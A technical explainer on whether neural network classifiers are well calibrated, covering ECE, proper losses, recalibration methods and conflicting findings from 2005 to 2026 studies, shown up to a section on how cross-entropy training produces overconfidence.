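# Are neural network classifiers well calibrated? The conflicting findings and what explains them

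## What calibration means for a binary classifier

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.8 should turn out positive. Studies disagree about whether neural networks are calibrated. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) found that they typically are on tasks with two classes. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, cited that result but found that the deeper networks of their own time were much more confident than accurate. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the best image classifiers at that time were well calibrated. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that a newer set of image classifiers was underconfident, meaning they were right more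 often than their probabilities implied.

### From logit to probability

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, positive and negative. A spam filter is a familiar example, with spam as the positive class. A neural network that does this job passes each email through layers of arithmetic, whose many adjustable numbers come from training on labelled examples, and ends with a single unbounded score z, the logit. The last step squeezes the logit into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function:

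σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function converts a logit of 0 to a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2.20 to 0.9, and a logit of −1.39 to 0.2. This probability, p, is the class-probability estimate, written f(x) for an input x. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).

With more than two classes, the network produces one logit for each class. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, so the outputs sum to one. The binary case is a special case, because with two classes softmax gives the sigmoid of the difference between the two logits.

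A sigmoid output does not necessarily match the frequency of the positive class. For example, doubling every logit in a spam filter would change every 0.9 to 0.988 and every 0.2 to 0.059. Each email would stay on the same side of 0.5, so the filter would make the same mistakes. The two sets of probabilities cannot both match how often such emails are spam, but accuracy alone cannot distinguish between them.

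### The definition

Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, a survey of the field, define a binary classifier f as calibrated if, for every probability p,

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p

Here X is a randomly drawn input and Y is its label, 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The left-hand side is the share of positives among all cases that receive the output p. The definition applies to groups of cases because a single email is either spam or not, and that outcome can't show that a prediction of 0.9 was wrong.

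For example, a spam filter might score 200 emails, giving 0.9 to 100 of them and 0.2 to the other 100. Of the emails scored 0.9, 70 are spam, and of those scored 0.2, 20 are spam. The filter is calibrated at 0.2, because 20% of those emails are spam, but not at 0.9, where the proportion is only 70%.

This error can lead to worse decisions when someone acts on the probabilities. Suppose that letting a spam email through does one unit of harm and deleting a legitimate email does four. With calibrated probabilities, as Silva Filho and colleagues explain, the policy that minimizes expected harm is to delete an email only if its probability of being spam exceeds 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. The filter assigns a probability of 0.9 to the emails in its first group, so this policy deletes all 100, including 30 legitimate ones, for 120 units of harm. Keeping them all would let 70 spam emails through, for 70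 units. If the filter had assigned 0.7, the same policy would have kept them.

A classifier can also satisfy the definition and be useless. Of the 200 emails, 90 are spam, so the base rate is 0.45. A filter that gave every email 0.45 would be perfectly calibrated, since 45% of the emails with that output are spam, but it would not separate spam from legitimate email at all. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of constant prediction to distinguish calibration from accuracy, meaning closeness to each case's true probability, P(Y = 1 | X). A classifier that predicts the true probability is both calibrated and as accurate as possible. Many other calibrated classifiers can fall between it and the constant prediction in accuracy.

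Most of the image studies involved many classes, and their main measure used only the model's confidence, which is the probability it gives to the class it predicts. In the binary case, confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p, so it is never below 0.5. The example filter labels its first group spam with confidence 0.9 and is right 70 times in 100. It labels its second group legitimate with confidence 0.8 and is right 80 times in 100. Its average confidence is therefore 0.85 and its accuracy is 0.75, so it is overconfident by 0.10. An underconfident model's accuracy is higher than its average confidence.

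Guo and colleagues called a model calibrated if its accuracy equals its confidence at every level of confidence. With two classes, this is not quite equivalent to the ordinary definition, although Silva Filho and colleagues describe it that way. A spam filter might give 100 emails a spam probability of 0.9, when 80 of them are spam, and another 100 a probability of 0.1, when none of them is. All 200 predictions have confidence 0.9 and 180 are correct, so accuracy equals confidence, yet both spam probabilities are 0.1 too high. The errors on the two sides of 0.5 cancel, and a study that looks only at confidence would miss them.

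### Reliability diagrams and the expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against predicted probability, so a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The example filter has one point on the diagonal, at (0.2, 0.2), and one well below it, at (0.9, 0.7).

Real networks rarely give two cases the same output, so the researcher groups predictions into bins. For each bin, the diagram shows the average prediction on the horizontal axis and the share of positives on the vertical axis. The practice comes from weather forecasting. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table from 1920 in which Hallenbeck sorted 123 rain forecasts into ten bins. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%. The point for that bin therefore sits above the diagonal, which means those forecasts were too low. When Silva Filho and colleagues merged the ten bins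 into two, most of the pattern disappeared. Very narrow bins, on the other hand, may hold only three or four cases each, too few to give a reliable frequency.

When observed frequency is plotted against predicted probability, an overconfident binary model's points fall below the diagonal on the right and above it on the left, because its estimates are too close to 0 and 1. An underconfident model's estimates are too close to the middle of the range, so its points trace a curve steeper than the diagonal. Image studies usually plot accuracy against confidence instead. In those diagrams, overconfidence puts the points below the diagonal and underconfidence puts them above it.

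The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. With N cases in M bins, let n_m be the number of cases in bin m, p̄_m their average prediction and ȳ_m the share of them that are positive. Then

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |ȳ_m − p̄_m|, summed over the bins m = 1, …, M

For the example filter, with one bin for each output, this gives

ECE = (100/200) · |0.7 − 0.9| + (100/200) · |0.2 − 0.2| = 0.10

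An ECE of 0.10 means that predictions differ from the observed share of positives by ten percentage points on average. The confidence version is calculated the same way but compares confidence with accuracy. For this filter, it is also 0.10.

The absolute value discards the direction of the error. If the filter had given its first group 0.5 instead of 0.9, the prediction would have been too low instead of too high, but the ECE would still have been 0.10. Two studies can therefore report similar ECEs for models whose predictions err in opposite directions. Only the reliability diagram, or the signed difference between average confidence and accuracy, shows the direction.

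A low ECE does not show that a model is any good either, since the constant prediction of 0.45 has an ECE of exactly zero. ECE also depends on how the predictions are binned. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, Hekler and colleagues used 15 with equal numbers of cases, and Minderer and colleagues used 100 with equal numbers of cases. Silva Filho and colleagues prefer to call it the *estimated* calibration error, because every reported value is computed from a finite sample. Flaws in this estimate affect some of the disagreements between studies.

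### Proper losses

Training a network means minimizing a loss, a function that scores each prediction against the actual label. A loss is proper if predicting the true probability minimizes its expected value, and strictly proper if no other prediction does.

Squared error, (y − p)², is strictly proper. Suppose the label is 1 with probability q and the model reports p. The expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

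The second term on the right does not depend on the reported probability, and the first is zero only when p = q. The Brier score is the average of this loss over a data set. Brier's original version adds the squared errors for both classes, which doubles every value.

Cross-entropy is the usual training loss for neural networks. It equals minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class, so its expected value is

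−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The derivative of the expected loss with respect to p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)). This is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the loss falls until p reaches q and rises afterwards.

Plenty of reasonable-looking losses lack the property. The absolute error |y − p| has expected value q + p(1 − 2q), which is a straight line in p. Whenever q is above one half, the line slopes downwards and the best report is 1. Here is the average loss on the example's first group, where 70 of the 100 emails are spam, for four possible reports:

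| Report | Squared error | Cross-entropy | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.70 | 0.210 | 0.611 | 0.420 |
| 0.90 | 0.250 | 0.765 | 0.340 |
| 0.99 | 0.294 | 1.389 | 0.304 |

When the true probability is 0.70, expected squared error and expected cross-entropy are both lowest at a report of 0.70, while expected absolute error keeps falling as the report approaches 1. Squared error and cross-entropy are both proper losses, but cross-entropy penalizes overconfidence more heavily. Moving the report from 0.90 to 0.99 raises expected squared error by less than a fifth and nearly doubles expected cross-entropy. If the event does not occur, the cross-entropy is −ln(1 − p), which grows without limit as the report p approaches 1, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average.

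The calculation shows that predicting the true probability minimizes expected cross-entropy, but it does not show that training gets a network close enough to that probability to be calibrated. Minderer and colleagues state that calibration is guaranteed if the model reaches the minimum of the loss and the data are unlimited.

### Calibration error and refinement error

The average proper loss of a classifier over the whole population is its risk, written Risk(f). It divides into two parts. For each output p, let c(p) be the share of positives among the cases that receive it, and apply the formula for squared error within each such group, with c(p) in the place of q. Averaging over the groups gives

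Risk(f) = E[(f(X) − c(f(X)))²] + E[c(f(X))(1 − c(f(X)))]

The first term is the calibration error, the average squared difference between the probability the model reports and the frequency of positives among the inputs that receive that probability. The second is the refinement error, the loss that would remain if every reported probability were replaced by that frequency. It arises because the model gives the same probability to some positives and negatives.

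The example filter's first group has an average squared loss of (70 · 0.1² + 30 · 0.9²) / 100 = 0.25. The second has (20 · 0.8² + 80 · 0.2²) / 100 = 0.16. Over all 200 emails the loss is 0.205, which divides as follows:

- Calibration error: ½ · (0.9 − 0.7)² + ½ · (0.2 − 0.2)² = 0.02
- Refinement error: ½ · 0.7 · 0.3 + ½ · 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.185

Most of the loss is therefore refinement error. Cross-entropy splits in the same way, with squared distance replaced by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The filter's cross-entropy is about 0.632, made up of a calibration error of 0.077 and a refinement error of 0.556 (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). Calibration error accounts for 12% of the cross-entropy, compared with 10% of the squared-error loss. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of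 Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended the split from binary outcomes to any finite number of outcomes.

Calibration error in this sense and the ECE measure the same gaps between p and c(p). The ECE uses the absolute size of each gap, while squared loss uses its square, which makes small gaps count for very little. This is why the same filter has an ECE of 0.10 and a calibration error of 0.02.

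Comparing the filter with the constant prediction, and with a corrected version that reports 0.7 in place of 0.9, shows how the quantities come apart:

| Filter | Accuracy | ECE | Calibration error | Refinement error | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.9 and 0.2) | 75% | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.185 | 0.205 |
| Constant (0.45) | 55% | 0 | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.2475 |
| Corrected (0.7 and 0.2) | 75% | 0 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.185 |

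The original filter is worse calibrated than the constant but has a lower loss, because only the filter separates the classes. For this reason, *Probability calibration*, a chapter in scikit-learn's user guide, cautions against reading a lower Brier score as better calibration. The same caution applies to cross-entropy, since a new model can have a lower total loss than an old one and still be worse calibrated.

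Refinement error has two sources. Some of it is irreducible, because the content of an email may not settle whether it is spam. The rest arises when a model gives the same prediction to cases that a better model could tell apart. Suppose the 100 emails in the corrected filter's 0.7 group were of two kinds, 50 with a true probability of 0.9 and 50 with a true probability of 0.5. Predicting 0.7 for all of them would be calibrated, so measuring calibration would not reveal that the prediction was wrong for every email. Giving both kinds the same prediction would account for 0.04 of the group's loss of 0.21. The other 0.17 would remain even if the filter predicted each email's true probability.

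There is a second way to state what calibration error is, and several of the later arguments depend on it. Let g be any function that relabels the model's outputs, for instance by turning every 0.9 into 0.7. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, prove that for any proper loss

calibration error = Risk(f) − min over g of Risk(g(f))

A relabelling depends only on the output, so it gives all cases with the same output the same new value. Because the loss is proper, the best value for each such group is its share of positives, c(p). The best relabelling therefore replaces each p with c(p), and the loss that remains is the refinement error. For the example filter, changing 0.9 to 0.7 and leaving 0.2 alone lowers the squared loss from 0.205 to 0.185. This drop of 0.02 is the calibration error.

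Błasiok and colleagues state that, for strictly proper losses, a classifier is perfectly calibrated if and only if no remapping of its outputs lowers its expected loss. Such a classifier can still be far from the best possible model, for example if it predicts the base rate for every input.

### Recalibration

If the fault lies in the probabilities attached to the network's outputs, recalibration can correct them after training. It uses a separate set of labelled cases to fit a function that maps each output to a new probability, and it leaves the network unchanged. Three methods are common in the literature.

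**Platt scaling** replaces σ(z) with σ(az + b) and fits a and b by minimizing cross-entropy. Changing a stretches or shrinks the logits, and changing b shifts them all up or down.

**Temperature scaling** divides the logit z by a single positive number, the temperature T, so the estimate σ(z) becomes σ(z / T). A temperature above 1 pulls every estimate toward 0.5, which suits an overconfident model, and a temperature below 1 pushes estimates away from 0.5. The logit keeps its sign, so no prediction crosses 0.5 and accuracy stays the same. In the multiclass version, T divides every logit, and the highest one remains the highest.

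**Isotonic regression** assumes only that the probability never falls as the classifier's output rises. It fits the non-decreasing step function with the lowest squared error. It can correct a distortion of almost any shape, but this flexibility makes it prone to overfitting small samples. According to scikit-learn, it does as well as or better than Platt scaling once there are around 1,000 cases.

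In the example, no single temperature corrects both groups. The filter's two logits are 2.20 and −1.39. The first group needs a temperature of about 2.6, while the second is already calibrated and needs a temperature of 1. Cross-entropy is lowest at a temperature of about 1.8, which turns 0.9 into 0.77 and 0.2 into 0.32. This lowers cross-entropy by 0.053, about two-thirds of the 0.077 that relabelling could remove, but the ECE only falls from 0.100 to 0.094 because the second group is now miscalibrated. Platt scaling with a = 0.62 and b = −0.52 corrects both groups, as does isotonic regression. A single temperature works well when a model's probabilities are too extreme to about the same degree on both sides of 0.5. Berta and colleagues prove that it removes all the calibration error in an idealised case where the classes are balanced and their logits have bell-shaped, mirror-image distributions.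 They note that imbalanced classes call for a shift like Platt's b.

All three methods need data that was not used to train the network, because a network fits its training examples more closely than new ones. The example filter might give about 0.9 to 100 emails in its training set, of which 98 are spam, while only 70 in 100 new emails with the same output are spam. A relabelling fitted on the training emails would raise 0.9 to 0.98, although the correct value for new emails is 0.7.

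Checking the relabelling requires another set of cases, because a flexible relabelling can look perfect on the cases used to fit it. If every case has a different output, an unrestricted function could map each output to its label and bring the loss to zero. Restricting the function to a small family such as temperature scaling avoids this but leaves some calibration error. When labelled data are scarce, cross-validation lets every case be used both to train the classifier and to fit the relabelling. Platt's scheme divides the data into three parts, trains on two and fits the relabelling on the third, then repeats this with each part held out in turn and averages the three resulting predictions.

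The cases used for recalibration must also resemble those the model will later classify, as Guo and colleagues explicitly assume. If spammers change their methods, a correction fitted to last year's email may no longer be right.

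## The 2005 finding: small networks on binary tabular tasks are well calibrated

The earliest of the conflicting results comes from *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005), which compared the probabilities from ten learning methods on binary tasks, before and after recalibration. The methods were neural networks, logistic regression, naive Bayes, nearest neighbours, support vector machines, single decision trees and four methods that combine many trees: bagged trees, random forests, boosted trees and boosted stumps (trees with a single split).

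All eight tasks were tabular, meaning that each case is a row of measurements with a label.

| Data set | Positive class | Test cases | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADULT | High income, from census records | 35,222 | 25% |
| COV_TYPE | The most common type of forest cover | 25,000 | 36% |
| LETTER.P1 | The letter O | 14,000 | 3% |
| LETTER.P2 | Letters A to M | 14,000 | 53% |
| MEDIS | Medical data | 8,199 | 11% |
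| MG | Medical data | 12,807 | 17% |
| SLAC | Particle physics data | 25,000 | 50% |
| HS | One soybean class, from aerial imaging | 4,366 | 24% |

For each task, they trained every method on the same 4,000 randomly drawn cases and tried many settings, including many network sizes. They fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression on 1,000 separate cases. They then drew reliability diagrams with ten equal-width bins, using test cases that had been used for neither training nor calibration.

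### What the diagrams showed

The points for neural networks lay close to the diagonal. Recalibration appeared to help only on COV_TYPE, and only a little. Most of the networks' predictions were near 0 or 1 on the LETTER and HS tasks, while many were in between on SLAC, where the classes overlap heavily.

Boosted trees produced an S-shaped curve on seven of the eight tasks. Their predictions clustered in the middle of the range, so they were underconfident. Boosted stumps and support vector machines had the same distortion. This is not very surprising for support vector machines, because their raw scores are not probabilities, and Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had only rescaled them to run from 0 to 1.

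Naive Bayes erred in the opposite direction. It assumes that the attributes are independent within each class, so it counts overlapping evidence more than once and pushes its estimates toward 0 and 1. Logistic regression and bagged trees were well calibrated, like the networks. Random forests were calibrated on some tasks and slightly underconfident on others, which Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana attributed to averaging. If the forest should predict 0, its average is 0 only when every tree predicts 0, so any noise in the trees can only raise it.

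Recalibrating the networks tended to make them slightly worse, partly because of how the 2005 study applied Platt scaling. It fitted a sigmoid to the network's output, which is already a probability, rather than to the logit. A sigmoid of the logit can leave a calibrated model unchanged, with a = 1 and b = 0, but no choice of a and b makes σ(ap + b) equal p for every probability p. With a = 5 and b = −2.5, for instance, the curve stays within about 0.03 of the diagonal between 0.1 and 0.9, but it turns a prediction of 0 into 0.08 and a prediction of 1 into 0.92. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana saw this effect in their histograms, where Platt scaling moved the networks' predictions away from 0 and 1.

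They also varied the number of recalibration cases from 32 to 8,192 and measured squared error. Neither method improved networks much, even with the largest sets, and both made them worse with small sets. Boosted trees and support vector machines improved even with small sets. In a final comparison, averaged over the eight tasks, the three best methods before recalibration were networks, random forests and bagged trees. Afterwards, the best were boosted trees, random forests and support vector machines. The networks started with better probabilities, but the boosted trees separated the classes better once their probabilities were corrected.

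### The explanation offered in 2005

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana traced the S-shape to maximum-margin methods, such as boosting and support vector machines, which are designed to place training cases far from the boundary between the classes. A neural network with one sigmoid output can be read as a linear classifier built on its hidden units, followed by a sigmoid that calibrates the result. On this view, the network has something like Platt scaling built in. The uncorrected networks' histograms looked much like those of boosted trees after Platt scaling, which fits this explanation.

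The analogy is imperfect, though, because recalibration uses held-out cases, whereas a network fits its output sigmoid and its hidden units on the same training cases. If a model separates those cases perfectly, a sigmoid fitted to them becomes a step from 0 to 1, a problem described in the 2005 paper. The built-in sigmoid should therefore help only if the network does not fit its training labels too closely. The much deeper networks that Guo and colleagues tested in 2017 could fit their training labels almost completely.

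### How the choice of models limits the finding

For each task and method, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana chose for the diagrams the model with "the best calibration before or after scaling" from all the settings they had tried, rather than a typical one. The diagrams therefore show only that some network among many was well calibrated on each task. A badly calibrated network of another size, trained on the same 4,000 cases, would not have appeared in them.

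This objection weakens the contrast with boosted trees less than it weakens the claim about networks, because the same rule applied to both. Even so, a boosted model chosen for its calibration after scaling may not be the one that looked best before scaling. On ADULT, boosting did best after only four rounds, and that model lacked the S-shape. According to Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, more rounds would have produced the S-shape there too.

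The final comparison instead used the model with the best squared error or cross-entropy on the 1,000 recalibration cases, and the uncorrected networks again did well. But selecting by a proper loss on held-out data also favors well-calibrated models, because calibration error is part of that loss. Both results therefore describe networks selected using held-out data, which is good practice but differs from using whatever network training produces.

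The diagrams are also a fairly coarse test. A bin with 2,500 cases, the average for SLAC and COV_TYPE, gives a frequency accurate to about two percentage points. On LETTER.P1, only about 420 test cases were positive and most predictions were extreme, so the middle bins held few cases. The study reports no ECE, and "close to the diagonal" is a judgement by eye.

### Current networks on the same kind of task

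*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of recalibration methods, used two much larger collections of binary tabular tasks. TabRepo supplied 832 experiments, each pairing one of eight models with one of 104 data sets. Five of the models are tree ensembles, one is logistic regression and two are neural networks. TabArena supplied 314 experiments on 30 data sets with eleven models, all of them neural. Three are trained separately on each data set. The other eight are tabular foundation models, networks pretrained on many other tables, often simulated ones. Such a model typically reads the labelled rows as part of its input and predicts the new rows without further training.

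Berta and colleagues chose the settings with the highest area under the ROC curve on validation data. This score is the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change it, so unlike the 2005 selection, this one could not directly favour calibrated models.

They measured what recalibration achieved by the drop in a proper loss on the test set, which they call post-hoc improvement:

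Φ(g) = Risk(f) − Risk(g(f))

Here f is the original model and g is the fitted relabelling. Relabelling cannot lower the refinement error, and raises it if g assigns the same value to cases for which f gave different predictions. A positive Φ must therefore come from a smaller calibration error. Apart from sampling noise, Φ for any particular method is a lower bound on the original model's calibration error.

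The table shows average improvements, multiplied by 100, for six of the nineteen methods. Quadratic scaling adds a squared-logit term to Platt scaling. Histogram binning replaces each prediction with the share of positives in its bin. The bins here each contain the same number of recalibration cases.

| Method | TabRepo: squared loss | TabRepo: cross-entropy | TabRepo: ECE | TabArena: squared loss | TabArena: cross-entropy | TabArena: ECE |
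|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scaling | 0.36 | 1.27 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 1.43 | 0.89 |
| Platt scaling, on logits | 0.30 | 1.11 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.85 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.24 | 1.26 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 1.23 | 0.63 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.23 | −16.22 | 1.81 | 0.15 | −2.91 | 1.00 |
| Platt scaling, on probabilities | 0.16 | 1.02 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| Histogram binning | −0.44 | −12.52 | 2.44 | −0.30 | −3.04 | 1.27 |

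On the all-neural collection, the best methods lowered squared loss by 0.0025 and ECE by a little under one percentage point. These gains are small, although even a uniform gap of five percentage points would add only 0.0025 to squared loss. They also varied a lot across data sets. The 95% interval for quadratic scaling's improvement in squared loss on TabArena is 0.25 ± 0.47 in the table's units, which includes zero.

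Rankings show more clearly how often correction helps. For each experiment, Berta and colleagues computed the share of competing methods that each method beat, counting the uncorrected model as a competitor. On TabRepo the best methods reached about 0.6 and the uncorrected model about 0.5, so no correction was reliably better than none. On TabArena three methods exceeded 0.7, while the uncorrected model fell below 0.5. Correction therefore helped more consistently on TabArena, the neural collection, than on TabRepo, which is dominated by trees, but it did not reduce squared loss by a larger amount. The collections differ in their data sets as well as their models, and the published averages combine TabRepo's two networks with its trees, so this comparison cannot show which kind of model is better calibrated.

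CalArena reports changes in error but not the models' starting errors. Two other studies give starting values for tabular foundation models, on collections that are not restricted to two classes. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average confidence ECE of 0.043 for TabPFN and 0.042 for TabICL over 49 data sets. *TabTune* (2025) compares several strategies for adapting the models to the data. The lowest averages on its three collections range from 0.028 to 0.043 for TabPFN and from 0.022 to 0.037 for TabICL, but with other strategies TabICL's ECE reached 0.12 on one collection and 0.20 on another. Noise probably accounts for part of even the low values, because binned estimates tend to be too high on small test sets.

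A simulation avoids that problem, because the researcher knows every case's true probability. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, generated binary outcomes for simulated patients and compared three foundation models with a penalized logistic regression. His main measure is the average absolute distance between the predictions and a smoothed curve of the true risk, which resembles an ECE without bins. With 10% positives and 3,000 training cases, close to the 4,000 in the 2005 study, this distance was 0.013 for TabICLv2, about 0.007 for TabPFN-3.5, and 0.006 to 0.009 for the regression.

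TabICLv2's larger error appears to come mostly from its temperature setting. Its developers divide all logits by 0.9, which makes the predictions more extreme. If the original logits were calibrated, the true log-odds would be 0.9 times the reported ones, so a regression of true on reported log-odds would have a slope of 0.9. Ebrahim measured a median slope that settled near 0.9 as the training set grew. When he set the temperature to 1.0, with 10% positives and 3,000 cases, the slope was close to 1.

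An average error below one percentage point would be too small to see in a ten-bin diagram like those of 2005. These models still do not always meet a stricter standard. Ebrahim called a model weakly calibrated if its average prediction was within 0.01 of the truth and the slope and intercept of that regression were each within 0.1 of their ideal values. With 3,000 cases and event rates of 10% or 30%, TabPFN-3.5, Mitra-v2 and logistic regression each produced such a model from between 63% and 83% of training samples. Logistic regression missed the standard about as often even when its form matched the simulated data exactly, so the misses are due more to the limited sample than to anything particular to networks.

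### When recalibration did harm

Recalibrating on a small set of cases can still do harm, as Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found. In one of Ebrahim's scenarios, with 500 training cases, fitting Platt scaling to the logits on 100 further cases raised TabPFN-3.5's error from 0.015 to 0.035. With 3,000 training cases, even recalibrating on 500 cases raised the error of TabPFN-3.5, Mitra-v2 and logistic regression by 0.004 to 0.011. There was little error to correct, and the correction added noise. Recalibration helped when the population changed. In data from a stroke trial, 80% of the training patients had died or become dependent, compared with only 55% of the test patients. Recalibrating on 500 local patients reduced the estimated error from between 0.20 and 0.22 to between 0.014 and 0.023.

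The corrections probably harmed networks in 2005 partly because of the methods chosen, and not only because the networks were already well calibrated. In CalArena, histogram binning lowered ECE the most of any method on TabRepo but also raised squared loss the most, because it assigned the same probability to cases that the model had scored differently. Isotonic regression improved squared loss on average but made cross-entropy much worse, because it can output exactly 0 or 1. Platt scaling on probabilities, the version used in 2005, gained less than Platt scaling on logits in both collections, and on TabRepo it ranked below no correction.

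*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) compares individual models, testing 21 classifiers on the 30 binary TabArena tasks with five recalibration methods. Averaged over all classifiers and tasks, beta calibration, a three-parameter relative of Platt scaling, lowered cross-entropy by 13.7% and improved it in 67% of cases. Platt scaling improved it in only half. But TabICL, a foundation model, ranked ahead of its own recalibrated versions, and so did two methods based on boosted trees, CatBoost and the Explainable Boosting Machine. TabPFN did gain from beta calibration. The need for recalibration thus no longer separates boosted trees from networks, as it did in 2005. One likely reason is that current boosting software usually minimises cross-entropy on binary tasks, the same proper loss that networks use.

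These comparisons overstate the harm somewhat. Manokhin and Grønhaug took the recalibration cases out of the training set, so the recalibrated models also learned from less data. They also ran no significance tests. Berta and colleagues avoided the first problem by correcting stored predictions without changing the models.

The same study contains the clearest counterexample to a general reading of the 2005 result. A plain multilayer perceptron, the kind of network closest to those of 2005, tended to have a higher cross-entropy than a constant prediction of the base rate. Poor class separation alone cannot explain this, because the constant prediction already has the largest refinement error possible on the task and almost no calibration error. The network's excess loss must therefore be calibration error. Manokhin and Grønhaug used default settings and no model-specific preprocessing, which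 probably hurt the perceptron more than the trees. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had tried many networks and reported the best. Without that selection, a small network on a binary tabular task can be very badly calibrated.

Networks can also be poorly calibrated on tasks with only two classes. CalArena includes 13 binary experiments with image networks, which either classify medical images or distinguish animals from machines. In these experiments, Platt scaling on the logits lowered squared loss by 0.034, more than ten times its average gain on either tabular collection, and the uncorrected networks ranked last among all entries.

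## The 2017 finding: deep networks are overconfident

By 2017, leading image classifiers had more than a hundred layers. Guo and colleagues measured calibration for 19 combinations of network and data set, and most had an ECE between 4% and 10%. They contrasted this with the 2005 result for small networks but did not repeat the 2005 experiments. None of their data sets was tabular, and only one had two classes.

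### The measurements

Six of the data sets contain images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 45,000 small colour photographs for training, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. ImageNet has 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and SVHN has digits cropped from pictures of house numbers. The other two cover bird species and car models. The text tasks were to sort news articles from two collections by topic and to rate the sentiment of film reviews, once as positive or negative and once on a five-point scale.

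Most of the image networks were ResNets or close relatives. A ResNet is a convolutional network with shortcut connections around its layers, which make it possible to train very deep versions. For comparison, Guo and colleagues also trained LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998. They computed ECE from the confidence in the predicted class, using 15 bins of equal width. These are seven of the 19 results:

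| Data set | Network | Test error | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 44.9% | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 27.8% | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet, 5 layers | 15.6% | 3.02% | 0.93% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 6.2% | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 22.3% | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| SVHN | ResNet, 152 layers | 2.0% | 0.44% | 0.17% |
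| Film reviews, two classes | TreeLSTM | 11.8% | 6.63% | 1.84% |

The ResNet's ECE was more than three times LeNet's on CIFAR-100, but only 1.6 percentage points higher on CIFAR-10. Guo and colleagues presented LeNet's ECE of 4.85% on CIFAR-100 as an example of good calibration, although it is slightly higher than the ResNet's 4.60% on CIFAR-10.

The gap on CIFAR-10 is small partly because the ResNet made few errors there. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Because confidence cannot exceed 100%, this ECE cannot exceed the model's test error. The ResNet misclassified only 6.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and its ECE was three-quarters of that maximum. Its average confidence implied an error rate of about 1.6%, so it made nearly four times as many mistakes as its confidence implied. The same calculation for LeNet gives about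 1.2 times as many. Relative to the errors each network made, the old and new designs differ a lot on both data sets.

Guo and colleagues made a similar argument about SVHN and one of the news collections, the two data sets with an ECE below 1%. Error rates on these two were only 2% to 3%, and the ratio of ECE to error was comparable to the ratio on the other data sets.

The 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet had a third of the ECE of the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, at a fairly similar error rate, so deeper networks are not always worse calibrated. One plausible reason for the difference is that ImageNet's 1.3 million training images are much harder to fit completely than CIFAR-100's 45,000, which matters for the explanation that Guo and colleagues proposed.

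### Four factors, varied one at a time

To find out what had changed since the older networks, Guo and colleagues varied four features of the design and training.

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" tested the effect of depth using ResNets with 64 convolutional filters per layer, and the effect of width using 14-layer ResNets with different numbers of filters, all on CIFAR-100. ECE grew substantially as the networks became deeper or wider, while classification error tended to fall. Even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated.

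**Batch normalization** rescales the values that pass between layers, which makes deep networks easier to train. Adding it to a six-layer convolutional network improved accuracy slightly but made calibration worse, at both low and high learning rates (which set the size of each training step).

**Weight decay** penalizes large weights during training. Its use had declined, and the best ImageNet models of 2015 used a tenth as much as earlier ones. In a 110-layer ResNet, increasing weight decay lowered ECE, even well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. ECE rose slightly at the strongest setting, which Guo and colleagues thought might be because so much decay interfered with training.

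"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" introduces these results with the warning that "we cannot claim causality". The experiments are better evidence than a comparison of published models, which differ in many ways at once. But making a network larger also changes its accuracy and how closely it fits its training labels, so we cannot tell from the depth and width curves which of these changes raised the ECE. The depth and width results also come from one family of networks on one data set, the one where overconfidence was most severe.

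### How cross-entropy can produce overconfidence

The proposed mechanism starts from the difference between classifying a case correctly and having a low loss on it. In the binary case, let s be +1 for a positive label and −1 for a negative one. The cross-entropy for a case with logit z is then

ln(1 + e^(−sz))

The prediction is correct whenever sz is above zero, but the loss keeps falling as sz grows and never reaches zero. Once a network classifies every training case correctly, its training error cannot improve, but multiplying all the logits by any number above 1 still lowers the loss on every case. The network can do this by enlarging the weights in its last layer, so training continues to raise its confidence.

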